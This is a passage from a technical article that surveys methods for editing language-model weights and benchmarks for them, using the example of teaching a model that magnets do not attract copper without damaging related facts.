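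The first test used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and RippleEdit, a dataset of edited facts and questions about their consequences. On questions whose answer did not appear in the new fact, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. The unedited model scored 9.2%, MEND 8.2% and MEMIT 12.7%. The scores are low partly because many of the questions require obscure facts that the small model didn't know.

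PropMEND also raised the model's score on questions that the edit should not affect. Where the answer was not in the new fact, the score rose from 27.7% to 35.4%. The new facts can't explain this gain. The editor was trained on thousands of similar questions, so its edits may also have made the model better at answering questions of that kind.

Liu and colleagues then built a fairer test, Controlled RippleEdit, which combines new facts about invented people and companies with well-known connecting facts. For example, the model learns that Adam Jacobson was born in the US and is then asked for the currency of his birth country. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) answered correctly.

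| Test questions | Before the edit | Best other weight-based method | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same real-world entities and relations as in training | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities, such as other countries | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations, such as another property of a country | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| New entities and new relations | 9.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

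PropMEND did as well as prompting on familiar kinds of question but much worse on new kinds. A larger editor with more than seven times as many training examples scored 98.5% on the familiar kinds but only 17.8% on the new ones. Training on consequences was essential. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version on rewordings instead, its score on the familiar kinds fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

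These results suggest that an editor could learn to apply exceptions if its training included many of them. Each practice edit would need questions that the exception covers, such as one about a copper pan, and similar questions that it doesn't, such as one about an iron nail. An editor trained only on the facts in RippleEdit would probably not learn this, because PropMEND did poorly on new relations. PropMEND also has practical limits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, the editor is as large as the model it edits, and in early trials the edited models tended to write worse long answers.

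### Exceptions don't fit the usual format

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit take facts made up of a subject, a relation and a new object. To change "Michael Jordan plays basketball" to "Michael Jordan plays baseball", the editor raises the probability of "baseball". "A magnet cannot attract copper" is harder to fit into this format because it rules out an object without supplying a new one.

The choice of subject also matters, because it determines the key that the edit changes.

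| Subject | Possible form of the edit | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | "Copper is attracted by magnets" → false | Changes to similar metals, or to other facts about copper |
| A magnet | "A magnet can attract copper" → false | Changes to other facts about magnets, such as that they attract iron |
| Metals | "Metals are magnetic" → false | Changes to metals in general, including iron |

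Copper is probably the best choice of subject for a narrow exception, but even with a well-chosen subject, the edit may not reflect the word "not". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this with the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. It edited models with either "is English" or "is not English", then prompted them to complete either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same sentence with "is not". The models answered "English" in all four combinations. The edits had tied her name to the word "English", with or without "not".

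An edit that uses "A magnet cannot attract copper", with "copper" as the object, could make the model *more* likely to write that a magnet attracts copper. Making "no" or "false" the object avoids that mistake, but the editor might then associate copper with the word "no", so that the model also denies that copper conducts electricity.

AlphaEdit has not solved the problem either. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used it to write negated facts into models to help them detect false statements. Performance improved slightly on negated text but fell on the original, unnegated text in one dataset.

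### Editing judgements of true and false

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), Gupta, Mondal and colleagues edited a model's judgements of whether statements are plausible, which avoided the need for a new object. The model reads a short statement such as "soil absorbs oil" or "a tree kicks a ball" and answers "true" or "false". An exception fits this format well, since the edit only has to change the model's answer for "a magnet attracts copper" to "false".

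GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL did little better than guessing at first. The researchers therefore trained both models on the task, which raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on one dataset, PEP3k, from 51% to 77%, and then tried to repair the remaining errors.

MEMIT normally edits at the last token of the subject. Whether a statement is plausible depends on all its parts, so Gupta and colleagues also tried edits at the verb and the object, and searched more widely for the best layers to edit. Editing at the verb worked best on PEP3k, and editing at the object worked best on the other dataset, 20Q. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL on a set of PEP3k errors and related statements.

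| Method | Corrected statement | Rewordings right | Supporting reasons accepted | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 0% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 39.6% | 39.9% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 99.6% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 25.9% |
| Edit at the subject | 72.1% | 47.9% | 35.9% | 72.7% |
| Edit at the verb | 87.9% | 37.4% | 31.1% | 58.2% |
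| Edit at the object | 75.5% | 44.0% | 34.7% | 58.0% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing gives a better balance than fine-tuning. On the full set of test statements, the edit at the verb made 7% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 55% for the longer fine-tuning. But the edits mostly changed the model's answer to the corrected statement itself. The edit at the verb raised accuracy on rewordings by less than 4 points and did not raise it on the supporting reasons.

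Results for synonyms fit the idea that edits spread through similar keys. Suppose the editor corrects "soil absorbs oil" at its object, "oil". Ideally, the correction would also apply to "dirt absorbs oil", which keeps that word, and to "soil absorbs grease", which replaces it. On PEP3k, edits at the object raised accuracy from 21% to 58% when a synonym replaced the subject, but only from 23% to 28% when one replaced the object. An edit made at "copper" might therefore work for "a fridge magnet attracts copper" but not for "a magnet attracts Cu".

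Two of the measures have weaknesses. The "supporting reasons" are premises for the correction, such as "legs are needed to kick a ball", rather than consequences of it. They are also all supposed to be true, so a model that answered "true" more often would score better without any reasoning. One of them, "Inanimate objects cannot make noise", is itself an over-general belief, since alarm clocks make noise. The last column, like a strict test of locality, rewards a model for leaving wrong answers unchanged.

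### Making a bad generalisation less likely

An editing method could also target the general claim directly. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *canonical example* as one simple instance of what a model should write, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", or should not write, such as "All researchers are coldhearted". When the model should not write the sentence, the method lowers the probability of its last word without needing a replacement. It could treat "All metals are magnetic" the same way.

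Hewitt and colleagues gave each method one example of each fact or stereotype, then tested the edited model on more natural text. They counted a stereotype as removed if the model gave the offending word a probability below 0.1%. They also required that editing raise the model's loss on ordinary text by no more than a small fraction, which was 0.01% in the main comparison.

A separate test for overgeneralised updates uses *hard negatives*, which are texts that resemble the correction but should not be affected by it. After a model learns a country's capital, for example, it has to complete a paragraph where the right answer is a different city in that country. After it learns not to stereotype managers, it has to predict an ordinary definition of "manager". For a correction about copper, a good hard negative would be a paragraph in which someone uses a magnet to pick up iron nails. The score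 is the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the right continuation of the text x, so a rise means that the update has spread too far.

The main experiments used Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The best method on average was *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It applied some corrections too broadly, especially when balancing "he" and "she" after job names. MEMIT did the least damage on hard negatives, but largely because its corrections had little effect. No method produced a meaningful improvement on stereotypes, the task closest to correcting an over-general belief.

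When Hewitt and colleagues marked the subject of each sentence for MEMIT, its gain on capitals rose from 2.7 to 21.0 percentage points, but its gain on stereotypes was still only 0.8 points. So marking the subject helps MEMIT write in a fact with a definite answer, but hardly helps it remove a bad generalisation.

Editing worked better on the Backpack, a language model that stores several vectors for each word, roughly one for each of its uses. Adjusting about ten of these vectors per example removed an additional 3.8% of stereotypes, compared with 0.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.1% for LoRA. Adding the resulting change in the Backpack's log-probabilities to those of GPT-J, a larger model, improved GPT-J too. However, adjusting the vectors did more damage on hard negatives than fine-tuning or LoRA, except under the strictest limit on how much the edit could affect ordinary text.

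A lower probability for "coldhearted" does not prove that a model has stopped believing the stereotype. It might express the same idea with "unfeeling".

### Which methods lead in 2026?

No editor leads on every model and task. AlphaEdit, a common baseline, does well in some tests. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), it averaged 0.43 to 0.54 out of 1 after a long series of edits, while MEMIT was close to 0. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when edits were made one after another, AlphaEdit worked reasonably well on Llama 3.1 8B but hardly at all on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and that changing its settings did not help.

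Researchers are still improving MEMIT as well. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a version with extra training goals that keep the edited model's way of recalling facts close to the original's. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), a new variant, MEMIT-BE, did better over thousands of single edits than HSE, a rival that also takes earlier edits into account. The same paper introduces MEMIT-BE, so the comparison is not independent, and it covers only old models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J).

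Some newer editors may suit exceptions better because they don't need a marked subject. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes UltraEdit, which makes no assumptions about the subject and needs no training of its own. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), UltraEdit calculates the change in one step from the model's internal state and the fine-tuning adjustment. RLEdit, like MEND, trains a separate editor, but rewards it for success over a series of edits.

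Another option is to alter the model's internal vectors as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, does this only when a separate detector classifies a question as within the scope of the correction, much as SERAC does with its stored corrections. MEGA beat ROME and MEMIT on average in one set of tests, but ROME did better with Llama 2 7B in another set, which included the consequences of edits. Each set had only 120 edits.

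These rankings are of limited use for choosing an editor for exceptions, because they are based mainly on facts with a subject, a relation and a new object. Many also measure how well an editor handles hundreds or thousands of corrections, which matters little to someone adding one fact about copper. It would be more useful to compare how each editor handles the word "not", the copper pan and the iron nail.

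## Do weight edits reach related answers and leave others alone?

No published benchmark appears to compare how editors handle the copper pan and the iron nail. The closest ones test edits to categories, definitions, scientific rules and facts about people. In most of them, the edited answer usually changes, but answers that follow from it often do not, and some answers that should have stayed the same also change.

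### The formulas, applied to copper

Let f be the model before the edit and f⁺ the model after it, so that f(x) is the original answer to question x. The edit is supposed to make the model answer question x\* with y\*. Let C be the set of other questions whose answers should change, with yᵢ as the right new answer to xᵢ, and let K be the set of questions whose answers should stay. The three measures are then

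- edit success = 1[f⁺(x\*) = y\*]
- propagation = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f⁺(xᵢ) = yᵢ], summed over C
- locality = (1/|K|) Σ 1[f⁺(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ)], summed over K

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and |C| is the number of questions in C. Papers on editing also call edit success "reliability" or "efficacy", and locality "specificity". They call propagation to rewordings "generalisation" and propagation to consequences "portability".

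Here is an invented result for an edit with "a magnet cannot attract copper". The model answered "yes" to every question beforehand.

| Question | Answer after the edit | Counts towards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a magnet attract copper? | No | Edit success | 1 |
| Does copper stick to magnets? | No | Propagation | 1 |
| Can a magnet pick up a copper wire? | No | Propagation | 1 |
| Can a magnet pick up a copper pan? | Yes | Propagation | 0 |
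| Can a magnet pick up an iron nail? | No | Locality | 0 |
| Can a magnet pick up a nickel bar? | Yes | Locality | 1 |
| Does copper conduct electricity? | Yes | Locality | 1 |
| Is Chile a country? | Yes | Locality | 1 |

Edit success is 1, propagation is 2/3 and locality is 3/4. Locality depends heavily on the choice of questions. Adding 16 questions like the one about Chile, whose answers almost any edit would leave alone, would raise the locality score to 19/20, but the model would still be wrong about the nail.

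Suppose the edited model also answers that a magnet can't pick up aluminium foil. If the tester includes this question in K, locality falls to 3/5, although the new answer is right. Some benchmarks compare the edited model's answers with the facts instead of with its earlier answers. By that standard, the score would rise to 4/5.

Comparing answers with the facts has drawbacks too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a dataset that many editing papers use. Only about 33% of the reference answers agreed with what Llama 3 8B said before any edit, so a low score may reflect mistakes the model already made. Even when the model agreed with the reference, its wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time. Scoring one token at a time is too lenient, because the model got 37.6% of tokens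 right on questions where it disagreed with the reference, partly because earlier tokens can make later ones easy to guess, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts".

Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, for example with the KL divergence. This detects damage that hasn't changed an answer. If the probability of "yes" for the iron nail falls from 99% to 55%, the answer is still "yes", but the divergence is about 0.54. A fall to 97% gives a divergence of only 0.009. But for an over-general belief, this measure has the same flaw as strict locality, so a tester would need to limit it to answers that were right before the edit.

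### Moving a subject to a new category

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether editing a subject's category also changes a model's answers about the subject's properties. For example, after an edit that turns a cobra into a dog, the model should answer that a cobra barks and plays fetch. The edit specifies only the new category, so the properties must be inferred from it.

The benchmark has 976 such edits, each of which moves one of 164 subjects to another category of the same general kind. The 41 categories cover animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. The benchmark also has 9,168 multiple-choice questions about properties. *Consistency* is the score on properties that the new category has and the old one lacks. *Invariance* is the score on properties that the two categories share. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

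| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | IKE | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning almost always changed the category, but its consistency was no better than guessing. ROME was much more consistent, even though more of its edits failed. Those failures explain only part of the gap between ROME and people. Even if every consistent answer came from the 78% of edits that worked, the consistency score on those edits would be about 0.55.

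IKE did only slightly better than ROME, even though it leaves the weights unchanged and here used only a prompt to imagine the new fact. Much of the problem was therefore probably Llama 2's reasoning rather than the edit. A stronger model might draw more correct conclusions from the same edit, but Powell and colleagues tested only Llama 2. The human score comes from 100 randomly chosen questions with the same "imagine" wording.

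Invariance was only 0.78 before any edit, so ROME did little damage by this measure. But the questions are all about the edited subject. They don't test whether the model's answers about other snakes stay the same after an edit reclassifies the cobra as a dog, which would be the equivalent of the iron nail.

An exception also differs from the edits in TAXI because copper has to stay in its category and lose one property, whereas the cobra has to gain the properties of its new category. An editor could do well on TAXI by strengthening the link between a subject and its category, but a stronger link between copper and metals would make it more likely that the model treats copper as magnetic.

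### Changing the definition of a category

A user could also try to correct the general claim and hope that the answers about particular metals follow. The closest test of this is ConceptEdit, a benchmark from *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024). It has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For example, if "publisher" is redefined as "very tall building", the model should stop classing Victoria University Press as a publisher.

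The main measure, *instance change*, is the share of instances that the model placed in the category before the edit minus the share it placed there afterward. The table covers edits that used the definition of a related concept.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
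| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 76.2% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 96.5% | 76.1% | 94.0% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 95.2% | 78.4% | 92.0% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Definition in the prompt | 90.2% | 88.7% | 81.3% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning had the highest edit success but almost no effect on the instances, which the model still sorted by the old definition. The fine-tuned Llama 2 had learned more than the first few words of the new definition. When it wrote definitions out in full, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one.

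An instance can fit both definitions if the two concepts are related, so a score of 100% may be too much to expect. But the results were similar when the new definition came from an unrelated concept. ROME's instance change on Llama 2 rose only to 34.5%, and the highest for any method and model was 35.6%.

A likelier explanation is that the model knows separately that Victoria University Press is a publisher and doesn't work it out from the definition. The same could happen with metals. If a model has stored "copper is magnetic" as a fact of its own, an edit to "metals are magnetic" may leave it in place. (Magnetism isn't part of the definition of a metal, so the comparison is loose.)

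### Facts that follow from other facts

Most later work on propagation uses RippleEdits, the benchmark behind PropMEND's first test. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 4,000 edits to Wikidata facts and about 19 to 27 test questions of six kinds for each edit. In the table below, every example except the one in the preservation row is about an edit that changes who someone's mother is.

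| Kind of question | Example | Closest equivalent for copper |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are the person's siblings? | Are all metals magnetic? |
| Compositionality I, a chain that continues from the new answer | Where was the person's mother born? | None, since "no" leads to nothing further |
| Compositionality II, a chain that leads to the edited subject | Who is the mother of Anna's husband, if he is that person? | Can a magnet pick up a copper pan? |
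| Subject aliasing | The same question with another name for the person | Can a magnet attract Cu? |
| Preservation | Does someone who wins a new award keep the old ones? | Is a magnet still unable to attract wood? |
| Relation specificity | When was the person born? | Does copper conduct electricity? |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged 38 to 66% over the six kinds, on models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. These averages include subject aliasing, which is little more than rewording the question with another name for the subject. The methods scored at least 86.8% on it.

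On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation, 37.7% on questions like the copper pan one, and 37.6% on other facts about the subject. The edits often failed to change related answers, and they also damaged other facts about the subject. On the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME.

When an edited model failed, it usually gave something other than its old answer. In a sample of 200 failures by ROME on LLaMA, 45% were evasions such as "unknown", 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant answers, and 20.5% were the old answer.

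Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The difference was smaller in TAXI, where ROME's consistency was 0.45 on rare subjects and 0.40 on common ones. Copper and iron are both well known, so they may also be hard to edit consistently.

Newer editors have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editor of the same name, reports results on 100 edits to popular subjects. On logical generalisation, SUIT scored 25.7%, AlphaEdit 21.0% and MEMIT 18.8%. All three scored exactly 0 on questions that resemble the copper pan example. These zeros might partly reflect the sample or the scoring, since older editors did answer some questions of this kind.

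Comparisons between editors on this benchmark also need care because it leaves out failed edits. Two editors may therefore be tested on different questions, and one that succeeds only with easy facts could look better than it is. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws no strong conclusion from its own scores for this reason.

#### The reanalysis of June 2026

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J and measured the wanted and unwanted changes separately. Their *positive ripple rate* is the formula for propagation given above. Their *negative ripple rate* is

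(1/|K|) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = oⱼ and f⁺(xⱼ) ≠ oⱼ]

where oⱼ is the true answer to question xⱼ. It is the share of facts to be kept that the model had right before the edit and wrong afterwards. The five editors include PMET, which is similar to MEMIT, and GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to help an edit spread.

| Method | Wanted changes made | Facts to be kept that were spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
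| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

The figures in the last column may understate the damage, because a fact that the model got wrong before editing can't count as spoiled but still counts in |K|. If GPT-J had gotten 80% of the facts right before editing, for example, a rate of 64.7% would mean that editing spoiled 81% of those.

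However, these facts were especially likely to be affected because they shared a subject with the edit. Huang and colleagues took the edits from RippleEdits but rebuilt the lists of facts that should change or stay. For an edit that changes the US president, the facts that should stay include the country's capital and currency. The rate is therefore an estimate for questions like "does copper conduct electricity?" and not for questions about Chile. Errors in the lists can't explain much of the rate, since an audit of 200 edits judged that 96.8% of the facts to be kept were correctly chosen.

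*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports smaller losses for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which kept 41 to 65% of the other facts about popular subjects after successful edits. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the models, edits and lists differ, but both show heavy losses among facts close to the edit.

Huang and colleagues also found that an edit was more likely to damage facts whose keys in the edited layer pointed in a similar direction to the edited fact's key, as in the invented example with copper, bronze and iron. Damage was also more common when the facts to be kept had keys close to one another. Moderate similarity between keys helped the wanted changes, but very strong similarity could hinder them when the related facts needed different new answers. These findings are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the similarity themselves.

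Their own editor, JNO, plans each edit together with a list of related facts that should change and nearby facts that should stay the same. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the best competing editor, and 72.4% on relation specificity, against 58.7%. JNO skips an edit when its plan looks unlikely to work, which happened in 3.7% of cases. It still scored higher than the competing editors with this check turned off.

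The difficulty is getting the list. A program can derive related facts about presidents from rules in Wikidata, but someone would have to specify that the copper exception covers the pan and the wire and not the nail and the nickel bar. Huang and colleagues prove that a limited list can't guarantee the right answer about a fact that isn't on it, unless one assumes something about how that fact is connected to those on the list.

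### Changing a rule

"Metals are magnetic" is a rule, and a rule has to hold in many forms at once. The benchmark RuleEdit, from early 2026, tests this with 80 rules, mostly from geometry. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, extended it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each edit replaces a true rule with a false one and comes in three forms. For the geometric mean, these are

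- a formula, √(a + b) in place of √(a × b)
- a description, "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers"
- an instance, √(16 + 9) = 5

Causal tracing suggested that GPT-J relies on layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and on layers 13 to 15 for instances. The researchers therefore built an editor, DMLE, that writes formulas and descriptions into early layers and instances into middle ones. They tested it on four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen2 7B. *Instance portability* is whether the model applies the new rule to numbers, and *rule understanding* is whether it follows the rule consistently in all three forms.

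| Method | Edit success | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.8% | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| New rule in the prompt | 93.2% | 50.6% | 29.1% |
| All three forms, same layers for each | 97.2% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All three forms, separate edits in layers suited to each | 96.3% | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| DMLE | 98.2% | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Averaged over the four models, DMLE beat the best rival by 13.9 percentage points on instance portability and 50.2 on rule understanding. However, the comparison favours DMLE because the rivals edited one form at a time, while DMLE received all three. Writing in all three forms without choosing special layers (third row) raised rule understanding from 19.6% to 82.5%, which is most of the gain. The choice of layers made a clearer difference to instance portability, adding about 13 points.

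This suggests that an edit about copper could be improved by including examples of its consequences, such as the copper pan, along with the general statement. However, the approach doesn't work equally well on every model. On Llama 3 8B, DMLE's edit success was only 54.2% and its rule understanding 45.9%. On the other three models, its locality was only about 50%.

The rules are unlike "metals are magnetic" because Wang, Zhao and colleagues left out rules with many conditions, which are hard to state consistently in three forms. A model is right to apply a formula for the geometric mean to every pair of numbers, because the formula has no exceptions, but it would be overgeneralising if it applied a rule about metals in the same way.

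#### When the benchmark's own rules are too broad

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to produce test questions automatically. A program searched a database for patterns that could serve as rules, and a language model used them to write questions about the consequences of an edit. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 831 questions from one existing dataset and 961 from another.

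The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large. The fine-tuned model's F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the right answer, was 24.6 out of 100 on edited facts and 0.5 on their consequences. ROME scored 10.2 and 6.1 on the same dataset and model. These scores are low even for the edited facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a successful edit spreads.

Knowledge Neurons, which changes the individual neurons it links to a fact, had the opposite result with GPT-2 XL. It scored 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on their consequences. The edits hardly took hold, so they can't have had many consequences, and the model could probably answer some of the questions without the edits. One sample question, for instance, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects "author". Moteu Ngoli and colleagues instead present the result as good generalisation.

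In the paper's main example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and the model is then supposed to change her husband's nationality too. This assumes that spouses share a citizenship. That is often true, but many couples are exceptions, and one spouse's new citizenship doesn't change the other's. A model that left the husband British would lose marks, even though it had avoided an over-general belief.

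### Do standard tests flatter editors?

Many of the high figures for edit success come from *teacher forcing*, a lenient scoring method. If the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the tester gives the model the question and checks its first token, then supplies "Massachusetts" regardless of what the model wrote and checks the next token, and so on. An early mistake therefore can't affect the rest of the answer, and the model never generates text past the last word.

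In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects editors' reported success. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions with answers, used six editors to correct those a model got wrong, and let the edited model answer freely. A language model then judged the full reply. On Llama 2 7B, the editors' average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. On ZsRE, an established benchmark, the average over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the scoring changed.

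Further tests on Llama 3 8B separated the causes. With a bare question, having the model generate its own tokens lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points. The score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when generation ran until the model ended it. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One correctly wrote that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

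Teacher forcing and cutting the reply short would affect a test of a copper exception differently. If the right answer is just "no", teacher forcing makes no difference, because there is no earlier part of the answer for the tester to supply. Cutting the reply short could still hide a serious error, since a model that writes "No, but it will pick up a copper pan" would pass a test that stops after the first word.

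Later work confirms that the usual scoring overstates how well editors work, but newer editors perform better than those Yang and colleagues tested. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored three newer editors in different ways on Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, written freely | Judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
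| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, so nearly half of the apparent success required no edit. AlphaEdit still kept most of its advantage under stricter scoring.

Gu and colleagues also object to using a language model as a judge. They argue that the right answers are usually shorter than five tokens, while the judge may receive up to 512, and that its verdict can depend on how the researchers word its instructions. The objection about length is only partly convincing, because a user also reads the whole reply, and a false statement after the right answer can mislead them.

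Gu and colleagues' more serious criticism is that all these tests only check what the model writes in response to one kind of question. When they gave edited models a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options, the models often picked the old one, even after writing the new one when asked freely. They conclude that such edits have not really changed the model's memory. However, showing the old answer may itself bring it back, so the choice isn't necessarily a better guide to what the model believes than the free answer. The result does show that the edit is fragile, since a user who asks whether copper is "magnetic or non-magnetic" might get the old belief back.

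Some recent papers score edits more realistically. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had another model judge their models' free-form answers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* also uses a judge to score free-form answers from 0 to 5, with instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. One answer got 0 because the model first used the edited fact, then retracted it and answered from its old knowledge. A test that searched for the new answer anywhere in the text could have marked this as a success.

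### Has anyone tested exceptions directly?

No published benchmark for weight edits appears to test exceptions to a claim about a category. Leidinger and colleagues used statements such as "penguins don't fly", but put them in the prompt. *CaseEdit* (2025) edits facts about household objects to give them unusual uses, properties or locations. These edits are close to exceptions because the object departs from what is normal for it, but they add something new instead of taking a property away.

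The everyday generics that Leidinger and colleagues used could provide the material for a direct test. The dataset has about 19,000 statements that either fit one of its generics or are exceptions to it. A tester could write "penguins don't fly" into a model's weights, then ask four groups of questions:

| Group | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases inside the exception | Can an emperor penguin fly? | No |
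| Other members of the category | Can an owl fly? | Yes |
| Other properties of the subtype | Do penguins lay eggs? | Yes |
| The general claim | Do birds fly? | Yes |

Scoring each group separately would show whether an edit was too narrow or too broad, which a single average can hide. The exact-scope condition in DeFAb could add a stricter test, which an edit passes only if every answer is right. For a false generic such as "metals are magnetic", the right answer in the last row would be "no", and the second group would need to include both iron and aluminium.

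The main obstacle to testing this is finding exceptions the model doesn't already get right. Almost all current models already answer that penguins can't fly, so writing that fact into their weights would prove little. False exceptions, such as "robins can't fly", would avoid the problem, but the tester couldn't check their consequences against the facts. Invented animals would also avoid it, provided the model first learned the general rule and several ordinary examples. Without those examples, only the general rule would support its answers about the other animals after the edit.

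## How many facts does it take to correct an over-general belief?

An edit that stops a model from claiming that magnets attract copper can work perfectly and still leave the model wrong about aluminium, silver and gold. To remove the general belief, a user can list more exceptions or state a better rule. Here are the three possible corrections:

- *one exception*: a magnet cannot attract copper
- *a list*: a magnet cannot attract copper, aluminium or gold
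- *a replacement rule*: magnets strongly attract iron, nickel, cobalt and many of their alloys, but hardly any other metal

The table shows which questions each one settles for a model that accepts exactly what it reads and knows nothing else about magnets.

| Does a magnet attract it? | One exception | List | Replacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copper pan | No | No | Very probably not |
| Aluminium foil | Open | No | Very probably not |
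| A titanium ring | Open | Open | Very probably not |
| An iron nail | Open | Open | Yes |
| A stainless steel spoon | Open | Open | Open |

The user can state the single exception in one sentence, without knowing about other metals. It fails by being too narrow. In DeFAb's toy example, exempting one penguin similarly left the mistake about the other penguin in place.

A list takes more work and will never be complete, because more than 80 chemical elements are metals and there are thousands of alloys. But a model that treats the list as evidence about metals in general doesn't need all of it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one exception lowered the more confident model's probability for aluminium only from 94% to 82%. By the same calculation, a second lowers it to 30% and a third to 11%. An ideal reasoner could therefore give up even a firmly held general belief after two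 or three exceptions.

That calculation assumes that the exceptions are a fair sample of metals, but a user's list usually isn't, because people choose what to mention for being an exception. Someone who names ten flightless birds gives us no reason to doubt that most birds fly. A model could also treat the list as complete and infer that magnets attract every metal not on it, or overcorrect and infer that they attract no metals at all.

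The replacement rule covers the most cases in one sentence, but the user has to know it. Its last clause is essential because "Magnets attract iron, nickel and cobalt" is consistent with "metals are magnetic", so a model could accept both and change nothing. The rule also doesn't settle some cases. Most 18/10 stainless steel cutlery is mainly iron and contains about 10% nickel, yet a magnet hardly attracts it. Gadolinium, a rare metal, is strongly magnetic in a cold room but not in a warm one.

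A new rule may also leave a model's answers about particular metals unchanged. Similarly, in tests by Wang, Mao and colleagues, models given new definitions of categories still put most examples in the same categories as before. It therefore seems sensible to supply the rule along with a few of its consequences, and several research groups have tested versions of this idea.

### Working out the consequences before the edit

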